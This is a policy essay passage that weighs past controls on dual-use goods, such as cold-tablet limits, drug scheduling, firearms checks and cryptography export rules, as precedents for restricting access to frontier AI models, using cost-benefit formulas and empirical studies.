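# Controls on dual-use goods as precedents for restricting access to AI models

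## What an access regime is and how the argument from precedent runs

A dual-use good has legitimate uses but can also cause serious harm. Governments have long restricted such goods, including chemicals used in both cleaning products and bombs, addictive painkillers, firearms and, until 2000, most software for encrypting messages. In 2026 the US government began to restrict the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models too. AI companies had already begun to reserve some models for customers they had vetted, and in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest. In July *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the administration was choosing which organisations got the most capable models from Anthropic and its rival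 OpenAI, though the White House called participation voluntary. By October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing a de facto licensing system under a framework that the government had not published.

The dispute is over who should be able to use such a model, and after what checks. The restrictions are too new for anyone to have measured much, so both sides argue from older controls. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would have the US treat AI as it already treats nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons systems, with the government defining the hazard and independent examiners checking the safeguards. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said a possible rule requiring advanced models to be proven safe before release would be like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. The Center for Data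 Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) rejects that comparison, arguing that drugs are physical interventions in the body, while models are information products, closer to software or publishing. In *Because We Can* (2026), the technologist Weeraman likened the June order to the old American export rules on cryptography. Weeraman thinks those rules did more harm than good because strong cryptography was already available abroad, so they restricted only American sellers and their customers overseas.

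People who want to restrict access to AI models cite controls on plutonium, while opponents cite controls on cryptography. Whether either comparison holds depends on what the older controls did and to whom, and describing that precisely requires a few terms.

### Terms

The cold remedy pseudoephedrine is a dual-use good because it unblocks noses but can also be used to make methamphetamine. US law keeps it behind the pharmacy counter, requires buyers to show identification and sign a log, and limits how much one person can buy. Together these requirements form an access regime, which is the whole set of rules on who may obtain a dual-use good, in what form and amount, and under what checks.

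Misuse is using a controlled good to do the harm that the regime exists to prevent, in this case making methamphetamine. Diversion is the movement of a controlled good from lawful supply into misuse, as when someone buys a box of cold tablets at each of six pharmacies and gives them all to a drug maker. Substitution occurs when a would-be misuser who is blocked switches to another source, product or method, as when a drug maker who can no longer get cold tablets starts from a different chemical. Diversion and substitution call for different responses, though people often confuse them because the drug reaches the street either way. A stricter pharmacist can reduce diversion but won't reduce substitution, and may well cause more of it.

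Two further terms describe the burdens a regime places on people it was not aimed at. Compliance cost is the time, money and inconvenience borne by legitimate users and sellers who follow the rules, such as the ten minutes a person with a cold spends in the queue and the hours the pharmacist spends on the log. Exclusion cost is the value lost when legitimate users are refused, deterred or delayed so long that they go without, like the customer who arrives after the counter has closed and gets no medicine. The loss is trivial for someone with a cold but serious for a dying patient whose hospital cannot get morphine. Exclusion costs are also much harder to measure, because a pharmacy's log lists every sale but not the customers who gave up.

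### The tools

A regime can combine five tools, and most real ones use several at once.

The other parts of an access regime depend on the first, a list of controlled goods, because a seller can only check for goods that a rule names. Many entries set a measurable threshold, such as a concentration or key length, above which the control applies. This lets a shop sell weak hydrogen peroxide to anyone while still refusing customers who want the strong solution.

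A licence is tied to a person. An authority reviews the applicant in advance (criminal record, training, stated need), and the seller then only has to check the licence. Of the five tools, licensing requires the most judgement, because the authority is in effect predicting what the applicant will do.

A limit on quantity requires no judgement of the buyer. It relies on ordinary users rarely wanting much, so it can only work where misuse requires more of the good than ordinary use. It suits cold tablets but would do little about firearms, because one gun is enough for misuse.

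Recording a transaction allows the sale to proceed and gives investigators records to search later. It may also deter buyers who don't want to be identified. Apart from that deterrence, the records are useful only if someone reads them.

The last tool is a border control, which requires permission before a good enters or leaves the country but may not restrict domestic trade. Intangible goods can be exported without crossing a physical border. Weeraman recalls that under the American rules on cryptography, showing source code to a foreign national counted as an export, even in a classroom.

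### Four regimes

Precursors are chemicals with ordinary uses that can also be ingredients of an illegal drug or an explosive. A 1988 United Nations convention aims to prevent illegal drug manufacture by listing the main drug precursors and requiring governments to monitor trade in them. The Drug Enforcement Administration does most of this monitoring in the United States. The European Union aims to prevent bomb attacks by barring members of the public from buying certain explosives precursors above set concentrations without a license from a national authority.

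Controlled medicines include opioids such as morphine, many sedatives, and the stimulants that doctors prescribe for attention disorders. UN conventions of 1961 and 1971 set the international rules for these drugs too. National laws then sort them into schedules by their medical value and potential for abuse, and let only registered doctors and pharmacists supply them. The regime is meant to prevent addiction, overdose and illicit sale. The 1961 convention also recognises a duty to keep these drugs available for medical use, so by its own terms the regime can fail by restricting them too little or too much.

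Firearms rules vary widely between countries and between US states. US federal law bars several groups, including people with felony convictions, from having guns, and requires licensed dealers to run a background check before a sale. Some states also require the buyer to get a permit first. The harms are homicide, suicide and accidental death. Suicide does not fit neatly with the picture of a dangerous buyer hidden among harmless ones, because the person at risk may be a lawful owner who had no intention of suicide when they bought the gun.

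Cryptography, the fourth case, scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. From the Cold War on, the US government classed it as a munition, and companies needed a licence to sell strong encryption products abroad. The State Department issued these licences, though the Commerce Department handled most commercial products after 1996. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home. Officials feared that strong encryption would stop the US from eavesdropping on foreign governments and criminals. A bank and a spy both use encryption to keep messages secret, so only the user's identity separates use from misuse.

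These four precedents leave out nuclear and biological weapons, which come up constantly in debates about AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from international agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls, examining each agreement's powers, its governance and the cases where states broke it. Such agreements are useful for studying how governments check on one another. They are a weaker guide to what happens when a restriction falls on the public, because hardly anyone outside a licensed plant has a use for plutonium, and shutting everyone else out does almost no harm. Cold tablets, painkillers, guns and encryption have millions of lawful users, as do AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the product that the June order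 took away as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### Hosted and open-weight models

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, but people without the file have to ask someone who has it for access.

The leading American companies have traditionally kept the file to themselves. They run the model on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*). Because a hosted model like this runs on the provider's computers, the provider can watch, limit or end its use. Most of the tools above have an equivalent here. A company can use a trusted-access programme to limit its riskier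 capabilities to verified users. It can cap how much a customer uses and keep records. Anthropic, for example, holds customers' data for thirty days with its Fable 5 model so that it can study attempts to get round the safeguards. A company can also withdraw the product from everyone, as Anthropic did in June when it had no quick way of telling which users were foreign.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are published, so that anyone with enough computing power can copy and run it. After publication, the developer can't close a user's account or read logs of how the model is used. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer loses control. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* distinguishes limits on API access from limits on releasing weights, because release is harder to reverse. Arguments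 about "restricting AI" are often imprecise because people don't say which of the two they mean. A government can lift a restriction on a hosted model the next day if it regrets it, and can still impose one if it regrets leaving the model unrestricted. Once a model's weights are published, the government has mostly lost the option of restricting it later.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the argument from precedent for restricting access to AI models runs like this.

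1. The control reaches the people who would do harm.
2. Those it blocks do not find an equally harmful substitute.
3. Legitimate users still get what they need at tolerable cost.
4. The harm prevented outweighs these costs.
5. AI models resemble the earlier goods in the respects that made this so.

The conclusion is that restricting access to AI models would also do more good than harm. The first four premises are claims about an earlier regime, which someone could in principle check. The fifth is that the result also holds for AI, and evidence about cold tablets cannot establish that.

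Any of the five premises can fail while the others hold. A background check at a gun shop may stop everyone who comes to the counter but miss the people who steal their guns, in which case the first premise fails and the second remains an open question. A regime may also block all its targets and still achieve nothing because they all had an alternative. Critics of the June order mostly challenged this second premise. Cody (2026) argued in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the argument, similarly said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce the specific behaviour it believed had worried the government. The word "equally" in the premise matters because a substitute that is slower, more expensive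 or less capable leaves some of the restriction's benefit in place. It is also much easier to show that a substitute exists than that it is as good.

The third premise can fail without anyone intending it. Anthropic reports that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad, which suggests that a restriction the company chose for itself, before any government order, kept some people from legitimate uses. The fourth premise is hard to judge because it requires weighing things that have no common unit, such as overdoses and untreated pain. For AI, this is harder still because much of the harm has not happened. The case in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* rests on near misses and the prospect of a major incident, which may be excellent reasons to act but can't be counted the way deaths can.

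The published comparisons, on both sides of the debate, are least thorough on the fifth premise.

 

The premise requires resemblance only "in the respects that made this so", so a difference counts against it only if it bears on why the old regime worked or failed. The Center for Data Innovation is right that a drug enters a body and a model does not. That difference explains why regulators test drugs for toxicity, but it has little bearing on whether a prescription rule keeps pills away from people who would sell them. A similarity can be irrelevant for the same reason. Even if AI is as dangerous as enriched uranium, the danger only explains why we would want a control. Nuclear controls are workable because the material is scarce, hard to produce and fairly easy to detect, and a file of weights has none of these properties once it is public.

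A valid precedent can also support controls on something other than the model. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* suggests that if making a biological weapon still takes DNA synthesis, specialised equipment and controlled materials, governments could regulate access to those instead. Such checks would depend much less on whether models are open or closed. Experience with precursor controls would then apply quite directly to AI risk, as a reason to control more laboratory supplies.

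People who cite failed precedents tend to forget that these need the fifth premise as much as successful ones do. If export controls on cryptography failed because anyone could copy the good at no cost, that is evidence against trying to control open-weight models, but it is very weak evidence about a hosted model whose weights have never left the company's servers. A control might also have failed because its drafters set the threshold badly or because nobody enforced it, and a later regime could avoid either mistake. Anyone who argues that a control "was tried and didn't work" therefore needs to say which premise failed. A regime that never reached the misusers and one that stopped them but also shut out the patients have both failed, but they call for opposite repairs.

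## When a restriction does more good than harm

The fourth premise of the argument from precedent says that the harm a regime prevents outweighs what the regime costs. That is a claim about a sum, and the first three premises are claims about its terms. For one year the sum is

Net benefit = M·h·b·(1 − s·r) − N·[(1 − x)·c + x·v] − A

where

- M is the number of acts of misuse there would be without the restriction, and h is the average harm from each;
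- b is the share of those acts that the restriction blocks;
- s is the share of blocked misusers who substitute, and r is the harm of the substitute relative to the original (1 if it is just as bad, 0.5 if it is half as bad);
- N is the number of legitimate users, x is the share of them whom the restriction excludes, and v is the value each excluded user loses;
- c is the compliance cost for each user who remains;
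- A is the cost of administration, such as inspectors and databases.

Suppose that without a rule, 1,000 acts of misuse a year would each cause $10,000 of harm, and that the rule blocks 60% of them, or $6 million of harm. If half the blocked people switch to a method that is 80% as harmful, s·r is 0.4, so $2.4 million of the harm returns and the rule prevents a net $3.6 million.

When s·r equals 1, the rule does not reduce total harm, however many people it blocks. Above 1, it increases total harm, even before counting the burden on legitimate users. Since s is a share and can't exceed 1, s·r can exceed 1 only if the substitute is more harmful than the original. If half the blocked people switch to something three times as harmful, s·r is 1.5, and a rule that blocks $6 million of harm causes $9 million.

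Some controls on the ingredients of methamphetamine may have done more harm than good. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) reviews a Canadian study in which hospital admissions for methamphetamine rose after some precursor controls, apparently because production moved from small producers to criminal organisations that were better at evading the rules. The paper's own data come from the Czech Republic, which tightened its limits on pseudoephedrine medicines from 2009. Arrests and non-fatal poisonings did not fall, and organised groups became more involved. But the Czech police made drug markets a priority in 2013, which would have increased arrests regardless of the limits' effect.

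Multiplying h by b is accurate only if the blocked acts are as harmful as the average act. Checks tend to catch careless people first, so if the most dangerous misusers are also the most careful, the formula overstates how much harm the restriction prevents.

The value v depends a good deal on how someone was excluded. Someone who gives up because of the queue loses less than they would have by waiting, since otherwise they would have waited. Someone the authority refuses has no such choice and may lose far more. Exclusion can also harm people who never applied. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), on access to AI for cyber defence, warns that tight restrictions could leave poorly funded defenders vulnerable while rich organisations get the new tools. If a small hospital were among those defenders, its patients would bear part of the harm.

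Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, express a similar comparison as a ratio. They divide the total harm of the misuses by the total value of the uses, then multiply by how much more the intervention reduces misuse than use. A result above 1 means that the intervention prevents more harm than the value it destroys. The ratio is convenient when nobody knows the totals. But it has no separate terms for substitution or fixed costs, and substitution matters a great deal in the case that follows.

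### What the limits on cold tablets cost buyers

Retail limits on pseudoephedrine are a good case for applying the formula because economists have measured both sides of it, though never in the same study. Oklahoma passed the first state law in 2004, and more than 30 states had followed by November 2005. The federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 took effect in 2006. Besides requiring behind-the-counter sales, identification checks and a log, it capped each customer at 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams (about three large boxes) a month, according to *State Approaches Taken to Control Access to Key Methamphetamine Ingredient* (2013), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

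Finlay, Stoecker and Cunningham (2015), in *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*, estimated the cost to people with colds. In November 2014 they asked 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to imagine buying a cold remedy. Each worker chose ten times between two pseudoephedrine products under different restrictions, an unrestricted product containing the alternative decongestant phenylephrine, and buying nothing. Prices varied at random.

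The economists then fitted a conditional logit model, which estimates how the price and each restriction change the probability that someone picks an option. They divided the effect of each restriction by the effect of a one-dollar change in price to get the discount that would make up for the restriction. The discount was $9.68 a box (95% interval $7.03 to $12.33) for behind-the-counter sale and $14.17 ($9.76 to $18.58) for a prescription requirement. Having to show identification had no significant cost for respondents as a whole.

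Oddly, respondents would pay $3.85 more for a box that came with a purchase limit. Perhaps they approve of limits as citizens, or perhaps some misread the choices. Either explanation would cast some doubt on the $9.68 as well. Finlay and colleagues also warn that people answering hypothetical questions may give too little attention to price, which would inflate all the estimates.

To get national totals, they started from the 203,734 kilograms of pseudoephedrine sold in 2010, which would fill 70.7 million boxes of 96 tablets at 30 milligrams each. They removed 19.5% for diversion, which left 56.9 million boxes for legitimate use, and arrived at about $550 million a year for behind-the-counter sale and $810 million if every state required a prescription. The article mistakenly says that 19.5% of sales "were diverted to legitimate use", but the arithmetic treats the 19.5% as the diverted share.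 Taken literally, the sentence would reduce the behind-the-counter total to about $134 million.

The $550 million estimate could be too low, because few people buy the largest box. GAO's 2011 figures from 11 states that tracked sales electronically work out to an average of 1.95 grams a box, while Finlay and colleagues assumed 2.88. At 1.95 grams, there would be about 84 million legitimate boxes, and the cost would be $815 million.

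The estimate could also be too high. The same respondents needed a discount of only $4.09 to accept phenylephrine. A shopper with those average tastes would take phenylephrine from the open shelf and lose $4.09 rather than put up with $9.68 of inconvenience. At that rate, the national cost is about $233 million. But tastes vary, and the people who still bought pseudoephedrine in 2010 presumably liked it most or minded the counter least. Shoppers may also undervalue what they give up, since Finlay and colleagues note that there is little evidence that oral phenylephrine works better than a placebo.

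The $810 million estimate for prescriptions has a similar problem, because it adds $14.17 to the cost of every box and assumes nobody would stop buying. Pink Sheet's *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine Approach* (2013) reports that an industry-backed study projected a prescription rule would cut use by 83%, with roughly 60 million people not seeking treatment. With x that high, nearly all the cost to users would come from x·v rather than c. Someone with a cold who goes without the drug rather than see a doctor loses less than the visit would have cost them, so the true figure is probably well below $810 million.

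### What the limits did to laboratories and to drug use

States introduced their limits at different times, so Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, could compare the change in each state when its limits began with what was happening elsewhere. They used monthly data for every state from January 2002 to March 2008 and allowed for each state's own trend. After the limits began, police found about five fewer methamphetamine laboratories per state per month, a 36% fall from an average of 13.9. The number of the largest laboratories fell by a smaller share, and that fall was not statistically significant, so production capacity fell less, by about 26%.

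These are laboratories that the police discovered. Some officers used the new sales logs to find more of them, so the true fall was, if anything, larger.

Drug use did not measurably change. The share of workers testing positive for amphetamines stayed about the same, with a 95% confidence interval within ten percent of the earlier rate in either direction. Positive tests in hospitals, the price of the drug and arrests did not change significantly either. Dobkin and colleagues conclude that people found methamphetamine made out of state, and they point to signs that imports from Mexico rose at about the same time. For harm from taking the drug, these results would put both s and r close to 1. By contrast, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the 1995 closure of wholesale precursor suppliers did reduce use.

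The null result is weaker evidence of substitution than it looks. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) estimated that laboratories with a capacity under ten pounds supplied only 35% of the methamphetamine that Americans used in 2004. Cutting that share by 26% removes about 9% of the total supply. Even if nobody had replaced it, the workplace tests might barely have detected the drop in consumption. The blocked cooks' customers may have bought elsewhere, or the cooks may never have mattered much to the national market, and it is hard to tell which from these data. In any case, the limits did not leave the market short for long. U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) material puts the number of past-year users at about 2.4 million in 2024, after a decade of growth.

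### The break-even value of a laboratory

If drug use did not change, the benefit of the limits is that they prevent the harm laboratories do to the people around them. Laboratories explode, poison children and leave toxic waste. The limits do more good than harm if the average harm prevented per laboratory is greater than the cost to buyers divided by the number of laboratories avoided.

Hosier (2013), in *Would prescription-only pseudoephedrine cut down on meth use?*, cites the GAO report's official count of 24,155 laboratory incidents in 2004. A 36% reduction is about 8,700 incidents a year, so dividing $550 million by that number gives a break-even value of about $63,000 per incident avoided. But the official count includes dumpsites and seizures of chemicals or glassware. Dobkin and colleagues' estimate of 5.05 per state per month comes to roughly 3,100 laboratories a year nationally,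 which raises the break-even value to about $178,000.

GAO's figures allow a rough estimate of what a laboratory costs the public. Removing the chemicals costs $2,500 to $10,000 for an average laboratory, decontaminating an average site costs around $50,000, and one Indiana police agency spent over $2,000 on each response. Tennessee spent $70.1 million on foster care for children from laboratory homes between 2007 and 2011, or about $9,500 for each incident the state recorded in those years. The total is roughly $64,000 to $72,000 for a site that incurs all of these costs. Dealing with a dumped bag of glassware costs much less.

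That is close to the lower break-even value and far short of the higher one. The total would reach $178,000 only if injuries and deaths added more than $100,000 per laboratory, which they might. *Injury associated with methamphetamine use* reports that one in five American laboratories is discovered because it explodes, and GAO cites two burn patients whose treatment cost over $2 million each.

Top-down estimates are much less favourable. RAND's *Methamphetamine Use Estimated to Cost the U.S. About $23 Billion In 2005* (2009) includes a category for the harm of production, which covers injuries and the cleanup of waste. High Country News' *Meth in the West* gives RAND's figure for this category as $61.4 million, about a ninth of $550 million. On that estimate, the limits would not have paid for themselves even if they had eliminated every laboratory in the country. RAND counts the removal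 of children separately and says it could not quantify some costs, but this hardly accounts for the whole gap. The value of h for a home laboratory is uncertain by roughly a factor of ten.

The exercise has other weaknesses:

- The laboratory count is from 2004, the box sales from 2010 and the survey from 2014.
- It leaves out A, the costs to shops and manufacturers, and the people who had already given up on pseudoephedrine by 2010.
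- The cost to buyers recurs every year, but the benefit may not. Incidents fell to about 7,000 in 2007 and were back above 15,000 in 2010, after cooks learned to make small batches in a single bottle and to send groups of people to buy the legal maximum each.
- If production moved to Mexico, so did the explosions and the waste. They count as prevented only if the accounting stops at the US border.

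Running the cost to buyers from $233 million to $815 million, with both laboratory counts, stretches the break-even value from about $27,000 to $264,000.

A small change in drug use would matter more than any of this. RAND's best estimate of the total cost of methamphetamine in 2005 was $23.4 billion, nearly two-thirds of it from addiction and early death. A 2.4% fall in that total would offset the whole $550 million, even without counting any benefit from fewer laboratories. Dobkin and colleagues can rule out a 10% change in the workplace tests, but they don't claim to rule out a 2% change. So whether the limits did more good than harm may well depend on an effect too small for the best available study to detect.

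### A few misusers among many applicants

The DEA's 19.5% estimate means that about one in five boxes of cold tablets was going to drug makers. Misusers are usually a much smaller share of the people who want a dual-use good, which makes them harder to identify.

Take 1,000,000 applicants, of whom 100 intend misuse. A check catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly refuses 1% of everyone else.

| | Misusers | Other applicants |
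|---|---|---|
| Refused | 90 | 9,999 |
| Approved | 10 | 989,901 |

The check is very accurate by most standards, yet 99% of the people it turns away are harmless. This is because the base rate, the proportion of misusers among applicants, is very low. The 1% of harmless applicants who are turned away therefore far outnumber the 90% of misusers who are.

The check can still be worth having. There are 111 wrongful refusals for each misuser stopped, so if refusals were the only cost, the check would be worthwhile whenever h·(1 − s·r) exceeds 111·v. Suppose each wrongful refusal costs $1,000, and the form and the wait cost each approved applicant $20. The refusals then cost $10 million in all, and the burden on approved applicants adds nearly $20 million, although people would complain about the refusals. The total is about $331,000 for each misuser blocked, or $662,000 if half of them find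 another way to do equal harm. That is a low price for preventing a mass poisoning but far too high for preventing one cook's batch of methamphetamine.

A second review raises the share of misusers among the people refused. The 10,089 people refused at first are few enough for trained staff to examine properly. If the staff clear 95% of the harmless ones and still stop 90% of the misusers, the final refusals are 81 misusers and 500 others. The other 9,499 harmless applicants are delayed, which for most goods harms them much less than going without.

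The accuracy assumed in the example is generous. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains that screening employees is harder than investigating a known event because the questions have to be generic, and the examiner and the employee may both be unsure what counts as a truthful answer. A licensing officer also has to judge misuse that hasn't happened yet. Automated checks can be much less accurate. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI classifier that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of other text. With those rates, the check in the example would stop 26 misusers and turn away about 90,000 other people.

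In real pharmacy checks, we know how many buyers staff refused but not how many of those buyers were misusers. *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements* (Hattingh, Varsani and colleagues, 2016) reports that pharmacists in Western Australia recorded 2.57 million requests for pseudoephedrine between December 2007 and February 2014 and denied 0.9% of them. They allowed another 2.2% as "safety sales", which staff make because they fear for their safety. The American tracking system blocked about 2.7% of attempted purchases in 2011, apparently mostly because the buyer had reached the legal limit. Organised buyers had less trouble with it. GAO describes a Tennessee ring of at least eight people who used more than 70 false identities to buy over 664 grams in nine months. The system blocked one of their purchases in that time.

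## Deciding what is controlled: lists and thresholds

Drafters have mostly decided which goods to control by naming them individually, setting a numerical threshold such as a concentration or key length, or describing a whole class by its structure or effects. All three methods can work reasonably well when a rule takes effect, but they differ in how well they work after misusers have read the rule and the technology has changed.

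### The five schedules

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 has five schedules. Before adding a drug, officials normally have to make the findings that the U.S. Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024) sets out for each schedule:

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use in the US | Dependence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None, and unsafe even under medical supervision | No finding needed | Heroin |
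| II | High | Yes, perhaps with severe restrictions | May be severe | Fentanyl |
| III | Lower than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical, or high psychological | Anabolic steroids |
| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited compared with III | Phenobarbital |
| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited compared with IV | Cough medicine with a little codeine |

Officials must also consider eight factors. Five concern abuse and its effects: the drug's potential for abuse, the history and current pattern of abuse, the scope and significance of that abuse, the risk to public health, and the drug's tendency to cause dependence. Two concern the science: the evidence on what the drug does and the current state of knowledge about it. The last is whether the substance is an immediate precursor of a drug already on the schedules. The statute does not assign weights to the factors, so two careful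 officials could disagree about the same drug.

The table has no place for a drug with a modest potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, because Schedule I requires a high potential for abuse and the other four schedules require an accepted medical use. The DEA has long held that such a drug belongs in Schedule I. This puts new drugs at a disadvantage, since they may lack an accepted use only because nobody has had time to find one.

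Congress can schedule a drug by passing a law. Otherwise the decision belongs to the Attorney General, who has delegated it to the DEA. The DEA must first ask the health department for a scientific and medical evaluation, and it can't control a drug if the health department recommends against it. How far the rest of the evaluation binds the DEA is in dispute. In a 2024 opinion, the U.S. Department of Justice concluded that the health department's scientific findings bind the DEA only until formal rulemaking begins. The Regulatory Review's *Who Is Really in Charge of Drug Scheduling?* (2026) presents the legal scholar Marks's argument that the findings bind the DEA throughout, and that the DEA's reading has led to unscientific decisions about drugs with therapeutic potential. Who has the last word probably matters a good deal, because police see the misuse of drugs while doctors see the patients.

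The Attorney General can also use an emergency procedure to put a drug in Schedule I, after giving thirty days' notice and considering only three of the eight factors. The order lasts two years, can be extended by one, and cannot be reviewed by a court.

### What producers do after a listing

Even the emergency route was too slow for fentanyl's chemical relatives. The DEA used it on 17 of them between 2015 and the start of February 2018. While reviewing those 17, the agency collected information on at least 492 overdose deaths from a limited number of jurisdictions. A chemist can alter the molecule slightly and sell the new, unlisted drug, and officials then have to wait for evidence of harm before they can list it.

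US prosecutors can treat an unlisted drug as a Schedule I drug if it resembles one in Schedule I or II and the seller intends people to consume it. But they have to prove the resemblance in each case, and the DEA considers this less effective than listing the drug.

The same thing happens with precursors. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) monitors how governments apply the UN drug conventions, and it runs a system through which they report suspicious shipments, thefts and laboratories. According to INCB's *Precursors* (2025), governments reported over 500 incidents in the year to November 2024, involving 147 substances, of which only 18 were under international control. These figures count kinds of chemical rather than tonnes, so they don't show how much of the supply escaped control. Some of the other 129 substances are presumably industrial staples that nobody would want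 to restrict. Others are what INCB calls designer precursors, which are close relatives of a listed chemical that have no ordinary use and are made purely to get round the listing.

Trade with Mexico shows a similar pattern. *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026), from NSDPI, a University of Virginia institute, analyses shipments of flagged chemicals from January 2020 to April 2026. The total volume stayed broadly stable, while the routes, companies and types of chemical changed. We would expect this if controls changed how traffickers buy without changing how much they buy, but it is not proof, because the same chemicals have legal buyers.

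International lists are slow to update. The UN drugs commission voted in March 2024 to add 18 precursors, and the decision took effect that December. Customs officers will wait longer for codes for the new entries, because the next edition of the international customs classification is due in 2028. The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA, 2026) assessed nine more precursors in 2025, and the resulting controls applied from 18 September 2026.

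A listing can still do some good once it takes effect. In March 2025, officials used INCB's advance-notice system to stop three tons of a fentanyl precursor listed only three months earlier, according to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026). We don't know whether the buyer then ordered something else.

Some authorities now watch chemicals that they haven't listed. INCB keeps a surveillance list of likely substitutes, and 42 governments use a voluntary version of the advance-notice system for them. China issues public warnings. In September 2026, Xinhua's *China warns against diversion of two chemicals for narcotics production* (2026) reported the latest warning, which covered two chemicals and followed a May warning about eight others. These measures are quicker than a listing and burden legitimate traders less,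 but a seller who ignores a warning may not be breaking any law.

### Listing a whole class

Regulators can respond to one-at-a-time substitution by controlling related chemicals before anyone makes them. INCB welcomed a 2022 UN resolution that encouraged governments to control groups of related chemicals for this reason. Of the 18 precursors that the commission added in 2024, 16 belonged to two chemical families and had no known legitimate use. The UN Information Service described the decisions as the first of their kind. But the commission listed each of the 16 by name, so the controls would still not cover a relative it hadn't listed.

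The United States went further with fentanyl. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily put a whole class, "fentanyl-related substances", in Schedule I. Congress extended the order several times, and the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made the control permanent in July 2025. The Act lists five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule, and any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of them is in the class unless another entry already covers it. The Attorney General may publish a list of members, but a substance that fits the definition is controlled even if it is not listed. A chemist can therefore tell from the structure alone whether a substance is controlled, before anyone has taken it.

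This skips the findings that the ordinary process requires. The class contains thousands of chemicals, and nobody knows what many of them do. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) suggests that this is why the DEA never scheduled the class permanently itself. Congress was more cautious in 2012, when it controlled synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate the active ingredient of cannabis. The definition covers a substance only if its structure belongs to one of five families and laboratory evidence shows that it activates a particular receptor in the body. This leaves out inactive members of those families, but somebody has to test each new one.

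Senator Cassidy's office (2025), which was promoting the bill, says the DEA reports that the fentanyl class deterred the creation of new variants. Sentencing figures are consistent with that claim but don't establish it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)*, courts sentenced three people for trafficking members of the class in fiscal years 2019 and 2020 together, against 1,918 for fentanyl itself. Traffickers may have avoided the class because it was illegal, or they may have had no reason to use it while ordinary fentanyl was so plentiful. The number of people sentenced each year for fentanyl had risen to 3,639 by 2024.

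Chemists could also avoid the controls by making opioids outside the class. Nitazenes, a different family of strong opioids, began to spread from about 2019. They are not chemically related to fentanyl, so the definition doesn't cover them. Two nitazenes had been in Schedule I by name since 1970, but those listings didn't cover the rest of the family when producers turned to it half a century later. Britain introduced a class control on nitazenes in January 2025. China now controls them as a class too, along with fentanyl-related substances and synthetic cannabinoids, and lists 412 drugs individually. The UN commission was still adding a nitazene by name in 2026, according to UNODC, the UN drugs office.

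Forensic's *2026 Data Shows Continuing Diversification of the NPS Market* reports that countries told the UN about 110 previously unreported substances in 2025/6, nearly a quarter of them synthetic opioids. Deccan Chronicle's *'Unprecedented Spike' in New Synthetic Drugs* (2026), a news agency story on the UN's annual drug report, already names the orphines alongside fentanyls and nitazenes. So a class control goes out of date as a list does, but more slowly, since a producer needs a new family rather than a new variant. It is hard to say how much more slowly from two or three families.

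### The case against broad classes

Critics most often complain that a class defined by structure includes harmless substances. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) notes that the 2018 order designated all substances in the class, based on their chemical structure, as having high abuse potential and no medical use. Some are probably inactive. One might even be a useful medicine or an overdose antidote, but a scientist who needs a special registration to handle it may study something else instead.

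Criminal penalties make mistakes in a class-wide list more serious. Human Rights Watch's *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-related Substances* (2021) warned that class-wide scheduling would worsen pretrial detention, mass incarceration and racial disparities in prisons. The 2025 Act expressly applies mandatory minimum sentences to trafficking in large enough quantities of these substances. A person could therefore go to prison for years over a chemical that scientists later find to be harmless. Rival bills included a fast route off the list for such chemicals, and one would have allowed resentencing, but the Act includes neither provision.

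Its supporters can reply that it made research easier. A scientist already registered to study Schedule I or II drugs can begin work on another Schedule I drug 30 days after notifying the DEA, and the DEA has 45 days to register other applicants or start proceedings to refuse them. But these faster procedures cover only research that certain federal departments run or fund, or that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared for human trials, so a company screening compounds with its own money, before it has a drug to put into trials, can't use them.

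I think a better reply is that N, the number of legitimate users in the earlier formula, is close to zero for nearly every chemical in the class. Nobody was prescribing them, and no factory needed them. Controlling a very broad class can still exclude few people if its members have no customers. It does prevent research that would have found a use for one of them. That is a real loss, but a good research exemption could largely prevent it. The reply wouldn't apply to a class of goods that millions of people already use.

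### Key lengths

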